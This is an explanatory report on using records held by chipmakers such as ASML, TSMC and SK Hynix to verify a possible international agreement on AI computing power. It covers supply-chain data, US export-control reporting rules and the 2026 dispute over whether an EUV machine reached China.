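# Private chipmakers as monitors of international agreements on AI computing power

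## Why would an agreement on AI computing power need information from chip companies?

Training and running the largest AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised processors, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them. People who want states to limit or track the most powerful AI systems have therefore focused on the chips, which are easier to track than software because someone has to manufacture, sell and ship each one, whereas anyone can copy software. A compute agreement ("compute" is shorthand for computing power) is an agreement between states to limit, count or track the chips used to train and run AI systems. None is in force. If states ever negotiated one, each would want to know how many chips the others had. Much of the evidence would be in the records of firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, although the states with the most at stake would be the United States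 and China.

### From a lithography machine to a data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as the data-centre processors of the American company Nvidia. Making one starts with a lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. These machines use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon. The older generation is called DUV. The newer one, EUV, prints finer patterns, and only ASML makes it commercially.

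The machines go to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For advanced AI chips, that is almost always TSMC, in Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that argues for halting the most advanced AI development. The paper also says that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

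A processor alone is too slow for AI work because it spends most of its time idle, waiting for data, so accelerators also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Joining the processor and memory into one unit is a separate step called advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of proposals for policing AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield.

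The chip designer, usually Nvidia, orders accelerators from TSMC and sells the finished product. Server makers then build the accelerators into racks, and a cloud company or AI developer installs the racks in a data centre. No single company has information about the whole supply chain. ASML, for instance, knows which factories own its machines but has no reason to know who rents the chips made with them.

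### What an agreement would have to count

Koopmanschap and Barten divide policing a compute agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. Inspectors, cameras and devices on the chips could do most of the first task, while manufacturers' records matter for the other two.

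Hidden chips are harder to find from outside when they are kept in smaller clusters. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. Some proposals would require states to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which is far below that size. Sales records and public documents are better for identifying owners, but they leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. The stock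 has certainly grown since.

The number of missing accelerators is the number ever made minus those that states have declared and those that inspectors have seen destroyed. Without production figures, nobody can calculate it, and the only check on a state's declaration is whatever intelligence services happen to find. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking from the factory also keeps working when the agreement has to cover quite small clusters, because it follows each chip and does not depend on a building being large enough to notice. They think that in the worst case states could halt production altogether, because so few plants are involved.

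By one count, six of eight published proposals include some form of production tracking, and only three include inspections inside chip plants. An agreement that tracks production without such inspections has to rely on the manufacturer's own records.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They expressly leave out the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that would decide whether TSMC actually hands over any information. TSMC's and SK Hynix's records would also reveal little about chips from China's own emerging supply chain, which Scher and colleagues concede already produces some notable AI chips. An agreement would need Chinese manufacturers to open their records too, or some way to estimate their output from the machines and materials they buy.

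### What one draft treaty asks of chip production

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes what such monitoring might involve. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft is one of the stricter proposals, since its purpose is to stop anyone from building such a system. Its drafters describe it as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

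Under Article VI, a new international agency would monitor every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. The monitoring would cover the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as well as testing, packaging and assembly. If the agency could not monitor a plant, production of AI chips there would stop until it could. Sales of AI chips between member states would need the agency's authorisation, which it would normally grant. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would have no presumption of approval, on the reasoning that a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can produce chips for many. The agency would normally refuse sales of either to non-members.

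Other articles would require states to give the agency a register of their chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. States would also have to announce any planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead.

All these duties fall on states. Article VI names no company and leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. The drafters' notes are more concrete. *If Anyone Builds It* cites Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the few HBM makers as the reason monitoring looks feasible, and suggests starting with HBM and processor production and key inputs such as EUV machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists possible checks, including audits of firms' inventories and a system in which the firms themselves document each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain.

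Scher and colleagues reworked the draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, and added a power to cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. Such a cap would be meaningless without reliable output figures. They also explain why chips are harder to verify than missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stand at a factory gate and weigh the vehicles that came out. Inspectors could learn much less about what a chip can do from its appearance. Scher and colleagues think, probably rightly, that AI chips are still easy to tell apart by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits, but an inspector would learn those things from the companies' design and order data.

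### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Neither the United States nor China has announced talks on any compute agreement, and what they have agreed about AI is much narrower.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither task requires one side to count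 the other's chips. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with even that commitment, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The United States and China are still opponents on chips. New American controls aimed at Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in third countries took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that AI chips came up in neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that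 he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, an analyst CNA interviewed, thought the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

The trade truce between the United States and China runs out on 10 January 2027. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and other chipmaking minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January, as VOA reported in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

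### How Washington reaches companies in other countries

With no treaty in place, export control is the main system that makes chip companies check their buyers, and the American version reaches furthest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs it for commercial goods with possible military uses. A company needs a licence from BIS to send goods on its control list to a restricted destination. Each licence covers a sale or class of sales, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, including the Chinese companies Huawei and Naura.

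A country's export rules ordinarily cover goods that leave its own territory. Such rules would be of limited use here, because the chips come from Taiwan, the memory mostly from South Korea and the lithography machines from the Netherlands. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, American controls also apply to certain goods made entirely abroad, if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or were made with equipment that is itself such a product. TSMC's plants use American equipment, so an accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in China can need a licence from Washington.

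In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, and it counted chips made with American machines as American. That definition covers effectively every chip on earth, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But BIS exempted equipment exported from a list of allied countries that includes the Netherlands, so the new licence requirement did not apply to the machines that ASML ships from there. The Dutch government has had its own licensing rule for advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023. The December 2024 controls also restricted HBM, and with it SK Hynix.

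The newest rule requires manufacturers to check the status of the companies that design the chips they handle. Since 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging firms anywhere in the world have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Most US allies have nothing like the foreign direct product rule or the full Entity List. CSIS attributes this only partly to missing legal powers, since the Netherlands and Japan have both imposed national controls on chipmaking equipment when they chose to. Willingness and enforcement capacity matter as much. So if the Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean government wanted customer data from its own chip company, the obstacle might well be political.

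### The company as a monitoring agent

A monitoring agent is a private company whose records or legal duties supply the information used to check whether others comply. Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, but the agent knows more and has interests of its own. The textbook case is a shareholder who cannot watch a manager all day.

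TSMC knows how many wafers it started for a given customer and how many working chips came out. An outsider who watched the plant, or even walked through it, could estimate the number of wafers only roughly and the number of working chips hardly at all, because the share of good chips on a wafer is a closely kept secret. TSMC's interests would also differ from those of the states that signed the agreement. It would be reporting on its own paying customers, a leak could help a rival, and a government that disliked a report could punish the company. The relationship also differs from that of shareholder and manager, because the states would give TSMC this work through their agreement without hiring it.

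A principal's standard remedies include rewarding honest reports, punishing false ones, and comparing one agent's account with another's. The chip supply chain suits comparison fairly well because every HBM-equipped accelerator needs both a processor, almost always from TSMC, and memory from SK Hynix or one of its two rivals. Memory shipments therefore provide a second, independent estimate of how many accelerators exist. Inspectors could use a mismatch to decide where to start asking questions, though it would not prove that anyone had lied, since companies hold stocks and discard defective parts.

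How a company behaves also depends on whom it reports to. It might report to its home government, which for ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix means the government of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea respectively. It might report to the US government, which is foreign to all three but can cut them off from American technology. Or it might report to a treaty body, an international organisation that receives declarations and checks them. In the scheme that Scher and colleagues propose, that body would answer to a council whose first two members are the United States and China, so a Taiwanese company would send its production data to an organisation that China helps to run. They suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections.

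The ground for reporting matters as much as the recipient. A company may report voluntarily, because a government asked or because it hopes for goodwill or a lighter penalty. It may report as a condition of a licence, in which case it can still refuse and lose the sale. Or a law may compel it to report, with fines or prosecution if it does not comply. The same company might readily file a spreadsheet under a law at home, negotiate over it as a licence condition in Washington, and decline to give it to either government voluntarily. Whether TSMC would share its customer data therefore depends on who would receive the data and on what ground.

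## What do ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix know about output and customers?

ASML knows where its machines are. TSMC knows how many processors it has made and which designer ordered them, and SK Hynix knows how many stacks of memory it has sold to each buyer. None of them normally knows who ends up using a finished accelerator. The parties to an agreement could get good production totals from these companies, but they would have to learn from someone else who the final owners are.

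### ASML knows where the machines are

ASML's output is the easiest to count because it makes few machines and they are huge. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons. By spring 2026 ASML had built 340, of which 314 were in operation and 26 had gone out of service. ASML gave these figures in a document for officials in Washington during a dispute described below. Bloomberg saw the document, and its report also ran in The Straits Times as *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*.

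ASML's machines need constant upkeep from its engineers long after delivery, and they continuously send data back to the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. ASML can therefore tell when a machine behaves oddly or goes offline. It also told officials that customers cannot move a machine without its help, because the handling is too specialised. ASML's engineers handle the spare parts inside the customer's plant, so the company should know where those go as well.

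ASML keeps these records for commercial reasons, so an agreement would not have to create them. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in reported 2025 sales. In its annual report for that year, ASML mentions that support engineers use AI to diagnose machines and make preventive maintenance more efficient, which would be hard without plenty of data from the machines. The fleet is growing, but it will stay small enough to list every machine. ASML can build around 65 standard EUV machines this year and plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027 (ASML, 2026).

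The older DUV machines are a bigger problem, because they are the ones China has. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that more than 300 are probably running in Chinese plants. Chinese engineers have used them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. A list of EUV sites would therefore miss the plants that make China's own AI chips.

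ASML's knowledge of Chinese chip plants also depends on whether it can keep servicing them. The United States already bans American equipment makers from maintaining some of the gear in China, but the Dutch and Japanese governments have resisted imposing a similar ban. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 to slow Chinese chipmaking, would stop ASML from providing maintenance, software updates and spare parts for machines in China. If it passed, ASML's engineers would stop visiting, and an agreement's monitors would lose one of their few outside sources of information on Chinese production. Critics of the bill warn that Chinese firms could take apart, modify and copy the machines, in which case ASML's records would soon be out of date.

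ASML does not know what its machines print, because the circuit pattern is on a photomask, a plate that the customer loads into the machine. An EUV machine at TSMC could print phone processors one week and AI accelerators the next, and ASML would have little reason to notice. The machine has to register each wafer it exposes, so its logs could in principle show how busy a plant is. But an advanced chip needs many exposures, and the number varies with the design and the process, so nobody could convert a count of exposures into a count of chips without TSMC's help.

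It is also unclear who owns the data that the machines produce, because ASML and its customers settle that in private contracts. A customer would probably mind ASML disclosing which plant a machine is in much less than disclosing wafer counts, which a rival could use to work out the customer's output. Even in the 2026 dispute, published accounts describe ASML giving Washington worldwide totals and an assurance that it knew every machine's location, but not a list of sites.

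### TSMC knows what it made and for whom

A chip designer sends TSMC a layout file that describes every layer of the chip, and TSMC makes the photomasks from it. The file gives the exact size of the die, the piece of silicon that becomes a processor, so TSMC can work out how many fit on a wafer. TSMC could also recognise an AI accelerator from the file, because its large blocks of repeated arithmetic circuits and very wide connections to memory would be hard to disguise. But TSMC's engineers may not look for these features, since a foundry's engineers check that they can manufacture a design and have no commercial reason to ask what it is for.

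TSMC then starts a certain number of wafers for the order and tracks each one through months of processing. Tests at the end show the yield, which is the share of dies that work. The yield depends on what counts as a working die, because designers often switch off the faulty parts of a large die and sell it as a cheaper model. The designer sets the tests, and an outside firm may run some of them. For AI accelerators, though, TSMC usually does the packaging too, so it also counts the finished units that leave its packaging line. That count is probably the best figure anyone has for how many new accelerators exist. The US government already collects some production information from foundries in quarterly reports.

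TSMC also knows where it shipped the chips, but the address may not show who will use them, because the designer chooses it and it is often that of a testing firm or a server maker. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC told investors that its position in the supply chain inherently limits what it can find out about who uses the finished products and for what. It also can't be certain that the company placing an order is the one that wants the chips, as it discovered when dies it had made for another customer turned up in Huawei processors.

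Other companies have the missing information. Nvidia knows which server makers and cloud companies it sold to, and the server makers know where they delivered the racks. If those companies reported too, inspectors could start from TSMC's total and trace where the chips went. If a designer were a front for someone else, inspectors couldn't trace the chips beyond the designer, and TSMC's records would show only that it had made the chips and who paid for them.

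### SK Hynix knows the first buyer

SK Hynix knows how many HBM stacks of each type it has sold to each customer, normally an accelerator designer. It usually also knows which accelerator the stacks are for, because a designer tests and approves a supplier's stacks for a particular product before buying them in volume. The stacks go to the plant that will package them, which for most accelerators belongs to TSMC. After that, SK Hynix has to rely on what the buyer tells it. A buyer could store, discard or resell stacks without SK Hynix finding out.

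A designer can also buy memory for the same accelerator from more than one of the three HBM suppliers. If SK Hynix's deliveries to Nvidia fell by a fifth, Nvidia might have made fewer accelerators, or Micron might have won part of the order. The parties to an agreement would therefore need figures from Samsung and Micron as well.

SK Hynix and TSMC work more closely on HBM4, the latest generation of memory, than they did on earlier ones. In 2024 SK Hynix announced that TSMC would help it make the base die, the bottom layer of each stack, which controls the memory above it. TSMC therefore has some idea of how many HBM4 stacks SK Hynix can make. This gives inspectors another number to check, but it means the two companies' records are no longer completely independent.

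### How well would the two sets of figures check each other?

Here is an illustrative example, with invented round numbers. TSMC reports that it started 10,000 wafers for one designer. Each wafer holds 60 dies, which is about right for the largest AI processors, and 70 percent of them work:

10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 accelerators

If each accelerator has one processor die and six HBM stacks, the designer needs 420,000 × 6 = 2.52 million stacks. If the memory makers report delivering 5 percent more, about 2.65 million, that would be enough for 441,000 accelerators, so 21,000 accelerators may be missing from TSMC's report.

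If those chips were H100s, they would draw roughly 21 megawatts, using the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten give for satellite detection. Satellites would probably detect them in one data centre but could miss them if the owner split them between several smaller ones. The chips would also fill more than 1,300 clusters of 16, the size above which some proposals would require a declaration.

TSMC could have made the missing chips without starting any extra wafers. If the true yield was 73.5 percent and TSMC reported 70, it made exactly 21,000 more working dies than it declared. An outsider could not tell those two yields apart, and engineers expect yields to improve by more than that as a process matures. In this case the memory figures would reveal the dies that TSMC had left out of its own report.

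But the designer might simply have bought some memory early. The surplus is 126,000 stacks, and if the 10,000 wafers were one quarter's order, that is less than five days' supply. Similar gaps could appear for several reasons:

| What inspectors find | Innocent explanation | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks for 441,000 accelerators, but 420,000 dies | The buyer built up a stock of memory, or some stacks failed testing | TSMC reported too low a yield, or another plant made extra processors |
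| Stacks for 399,000 accelerators, but 420,000 dies | The buyer used up old memory, or some dies are still in storage | A memory maker left some sales out of its report |
| Stacks and dies for 420,000 accelerators, but only 399,000 finished | Packaging spoiled 5 percent of the units | Someone recorded 21,000 good units as scrap |

False scrap is the hardest of these to catch. Each finished unit falsely written off accounts for one die and six stacks, so the two companies' delivery figures still match. Inspectors would have to see the scrap or watch it being destroyed.

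The comparison also depends on the product mix. Nvidia's H200 has one processor die and six stacks, while its B200 has two dies and eight stacks. The same 420,000 dies would make only 210,000 B200s, which would need 1.68 million stacks. A single total for all of a company's AI products would make the comparison nearly useless, so companies would have to report each product separately. Designers would probably object, because this would expose their sales plans.

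Repeating the comparison every quarter would help expose a large hidden production run. A buyer cannot build up stock forever, so an innocent surplus should shrink or reverse. If the same 5 percent gap appeared for four quarters, it would come to 84,000 accelerators, and an innocent explanation would require somebody to be storing about half a million stacks. Inspectors could ask to see them. Someone who diverted only 1 percent at a time would be much harder to catch, because ordinary changes in stock and yield would be larger than the amount taken. The comparison would also fail if a designer or a government persuaded both suppliers to leave out the same order.

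### Did an EUV machine reach China?

In spring 2026 the US government questioned ASML's list of its own EUV machines, which should be the simplest of these records. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned one of the machines had reached China. If one had, it would be among the biggest known violations of the American-led export controls. ASML has never had permission to ship an EUV machine there. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute, under heavy American pressure. The only EUV machine SMIC, China's leading foundry, ever bought is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware.

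After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML began circulating in Washington the document with its machine count, titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg made the dispute public in June. On 19 June ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

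Lutnick was concerned about a whole machine. Other senior officials made a narrower claim, telling Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence ASML had shipped EUV-related components to China, along with equipment for transporting the machines. They refused to show the evidence because they considered it too sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had evidence of an EUV machine in China. ASML repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. American officials had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

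The claim about transport equipment matters because ASML's defence depends partly on customers being unable to move a machine without its help. ASML denied shipping anything designed for use in an EUV machine. That wording does not obviously cover equipment for carrying one, or ordinary parts that fit both EUV and DUV machines. ASML may well have meant to deny all of it, but the two sides could also have been arguing about different equipment. An agreement would have to define exactly which parts and tools a company must declare.

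ASML also argued that the machines are so large, so few and so dependent on constant servicing that nobody could move one unnoticed, let alone run it. Several weeks before the story broke, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told TechCrunch that every machine ASML ever shipped is either with a monitored customer or has been dismantled and returned, and that ASML keeps its staff in China away from EUV technology, documents and training. Loizos (2026), who reported the interview in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, added a commercial reason to believe the company. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from permitted sales to China, and it would be risking that revenue for one illegal machine. She noted that none of this proves the allegations false.

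The Dutch government backed ASML. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to persuade Lutnick and members of Congress that the Netherlands enforces its controls strictly. On 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not investigating the American claim but would if there were something to investigate. In The Economist's article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, some people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a complete ASML machine had gone to China, but some thought components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected the Americans were really complaining about DUV machines, most of which ASML can legally sell to China.

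Some European officials and executives also worried that Washington wanted to push ASML into moving more of its business to the United States. Lutnick's department had agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, an American start-up that is developing a light source for EUV machines. These facts give Europeans reason to be wary of American motives, but they aren't evidence of where the machines are.

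By late November the argument had shifted to the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the bill went much too far and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### How much is a company's word worth?

ASML is probably right that none of its complete EUV machines is in China. The machines are very hard to move or run without its engineers, and American officials have shown no contrary evidence. But nearly all the evidence for ASML's position comes from ASML. It counted the machines, holds the connection records, and is the source for the claim that customers cannot move a machine alone. Anyone who suspected ASML of helping a Chinese customer would have no reason to believe this evidence. Bloomberg could not establish what information would have satisfied the Trump administration.

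An outside inspector could settle most of the question fairly cheaply, because there are only a few hundred machines, in the plants of a small number of chipmakers. Inspectors could check the serial numbers on site and ask each chipmaker for its own list before showing it ASML's. The 26 machines out of service need the closest look, because a dismantled machine cannot signal that it has been moved. Inspectors would have to find the parts of those machines or check the records of what happened to them.

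Even a complete inspection would not rule out everything that worries Washington. An EUV machine has about 100,000 components, and ASML's records would not show a part that a supplier sent directly to China. China is also trying to build its own machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. It had not yet made any working chips, and the Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028. Most industry experts think a fully working machine could take a decade. If China succeeds, even a perfect list from ASML will no longer show everywhere that EUV chips can be made, because ASML cannot track machines it did not build.

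TSMC's and SK Hynix's reports would be harder to confirm than ASML's. An inspector can examine one of ASML's bus-sized machines in person, but the reliability of a yield figure depends on the test data behind it, and last quarter's wafers have already left the plant. Inspectors would need access to the original test records, and perhaps permission to retest a sample of dies. A company would also need some protection from accusations it cannot answer. The anonymous officials who accused ASML of shipping EUV-related equipment said their evidence was too sensitive to share, so ASML had to respond without seeing it. If an agreement allowed governments to challenge a company's figures, it would have to specify what evidence they must show, and to whom, before the company had to open its plants.

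## What must they already report, and to which government?

TSMC already gives the American government some of the figures that inspectors would want. Every quarter it must tell BIS, the export-control agency, how many advanced chips it has sold to certain designers, and include the results of its checks on those designers. ASML reports mainly to the Dutch government, one sale at a time. SK Hynix seems to have the least to report about its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Governments wrote these rules mostly to keep chips and machines away from China, so the rules leave out much of the information needed to count the world's accelerators.

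### Why BIS stopped relying on the designer's word

The United States controls exports of AI chips according to their performance. The most powerful ones, if designed or marketed for data centres, have the export classification 3A090.a, and anyone sending one to China needs a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Until 2025, foundries relied heavily on information from designers to determine which side of the performance limit a new chip fell on.

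BIS's rule of thumb from October 2023 was that a foundry should treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a red flag, a warning sign that a seller must resolve before going ahead. By January 2025 BIS had decided this was too weak, and its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and pay a separate packaging company to build it into something more powerful. BIS issued the 2025 rule soon after TSMC's dies turned up in Huawei processors.

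BIS also explained that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a chip's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file. TSMC may therefore have no right to check whether a file it holds is for an AI accelerator. BIS instead chose two measures that are easier to check. The foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the die.

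### How the presumption works

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any advanced logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) they ship is a controlled data-centre chip. A chip counts as advanced if the foundry made it with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, a newer process, or non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old, so the presumption also covers processors for phones, televisions and cars.

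Unless the foundry can rebut the presumption, it must treat a phone processor as if it were an AI accelerator and follow the same licensing rules. The January 2025 rule gave it three ways to do so:

1. The designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
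3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

If the product contains no HBM, the limit in the second and third routes rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's ASE.

The foundry calculates a chip's transistor count instead of counting actual transistors. It multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up all the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres counts as 10 billion, well under the limit, while an accelerator die of 800 square millimetres counts as 80 billion, which is over it. Two dies of 200 square millimetres would each pass separately at 20 billion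 but fail in the same package at 40 billion, so the rule relies on whoever does the packaging.

A treaty could use the same test. An inspector could repeat the calculation without seeing the circuit design, by measuring the chip and consulting a list of TSMC's processes. The test is crude, since a large phone or networking chip could exceed the limit despite being useless for training AI, but it would be easier to enforce than one that depends on the customer's honesty.

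### Approved and authorized designers

The US government has vetted each approved designer individually. BIS named 33 in January 2025, among them Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others can apply, but not companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A committee of officials from several departments considers the applicant's compliance record, relationships with other companies, ability to prevent diversion, and home country's export controls. It may want to inspect the applicant's premises before deciding. Approved designers must promptly tell BIS about any important change in the facts they gave.

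An authorized designer qualifies without this vetting if it meets three conditions. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or a listed country friendly to the United States, neither it nor its ultimate parent may be in China or another place under an arms embargo, and it must agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry must pass to BIS.

BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer was to have it only for 180 days after applying to become approved. Shortly before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and produce 20 more approved designers. If BIS does not postpone the change again, a company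 that applies on the last day of 2026 will lose authorized status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS has approved it by then.

BIS presented the January 2025 rule as an answer to the industry's requests for clearer guidance on how to check a chip's performance. SIA, the chip industry's American trade association, still filed comments on individual provisions that March (SIA 2025). It says its members include nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. BIS did not discuss any comments when it extended the deadline a year later.

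### What TSMC tells Washington every quarter

The foundry's own reporting duty is in section 743.9 of the American export regulations, published as BIS's *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"*. "Front-end fabricator" is the legal term for a foundry. For each authorized designer, the report must contain:

- the designer's name, address and point of contact;
- the foundry's own name and address, at the top of each page;
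- a completed know-your-customer vetting form;
- for each category of controlled chip sold to that designer in the quarter, who designed it, its product names, its model number if the foundry knows it, and the quantity sold.

The vetting form has questions about whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the transaction is on an American list of restricted parties, and whether there are general warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag that it must investigate before shipping.

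The first report covered January to April 2025, and later ones are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. BIS put the duty on foundries because very few companies can make these chips, while many design or package them. It described the foundries as "best positioned to provide information that can help address potential diversion concern". By the same reasoning, TSMC would be a natural monitor for a compute agreement.

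Approved designers are exempt, however, and nearly all the companies that order AI accelerators in large numbers are on the approved list. TSMC's reports don't have to include the chips it makes for Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. Together, the section 743.9 reports therefore cover the smaller and less familiar designers and leave out most of the world's accelerators. BIS doesn't publish the reports, so outsiders can't tell how many designers or chips they cover.

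The exemption makes sense for BIS, because it is looking for shell companies and can ask an approved designer for more information if it becomes worried. A treaty body would want the largest customers reported first. The gap in reporting will also grow, because each time BIS approves another designer, TSMC can leave that designer's chips out of its next report.

To compare processors with memory, as in the earlier example of the 420,000 accelerators, inspectors would also need to know how many wafers TSMC started, what share of the dies worked, how many HBM stacks went into each product and where the finished units went. TSMC need not report any of these. It is also somewhat unclear which chips the reported quantity covers. BIS's explanation of the rule includes chips that the foundry only presumes to be controlled, while the regulation requires the quantity of chips classified under 3A090.a.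 Under the narrower reading, a foundry could leave out any chip that it presumed to be controlled but believed was harmless.

TSMC's reporting duty falls between a licence condition and a legal command. TSMC must report once it makes controlled chips for an authorized designer, but the designer must first agree to supply the information. A designer that refuses loses its authorized status, and TSMC can decline its order. No company has to accept these terms, although a designer with no alternative to TSMC has little choice.

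### What changed on 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication. BIS issued it, but its press release, BIS (2026), describes it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule removes two of the three ways that designers in certain countries could avoid needing a licence. National Law Review (2026) explains that the transistor attestations are no longer accepted if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, China or any other country on three American lists of higher-risk destinations, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers must now be approved or authorized themselves. A Singaporean company that designs phone processors could previously rely on TSMC to certify that its chip was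 small. Now it generally needs approval, unless it is the local arm of a company that qualifies as authorized. A Chinese designer cannot get either status, so it has to apply for a licence.

The foundry must check where each designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, because either can disqualify it. The worldwide licence requirement for data-centre-class chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized first appeared in January 2025. It was then based on the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of country tiers that BIS never enforced. The November rule formally abolished the tiers and wrote the requirement into the regulations separately. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

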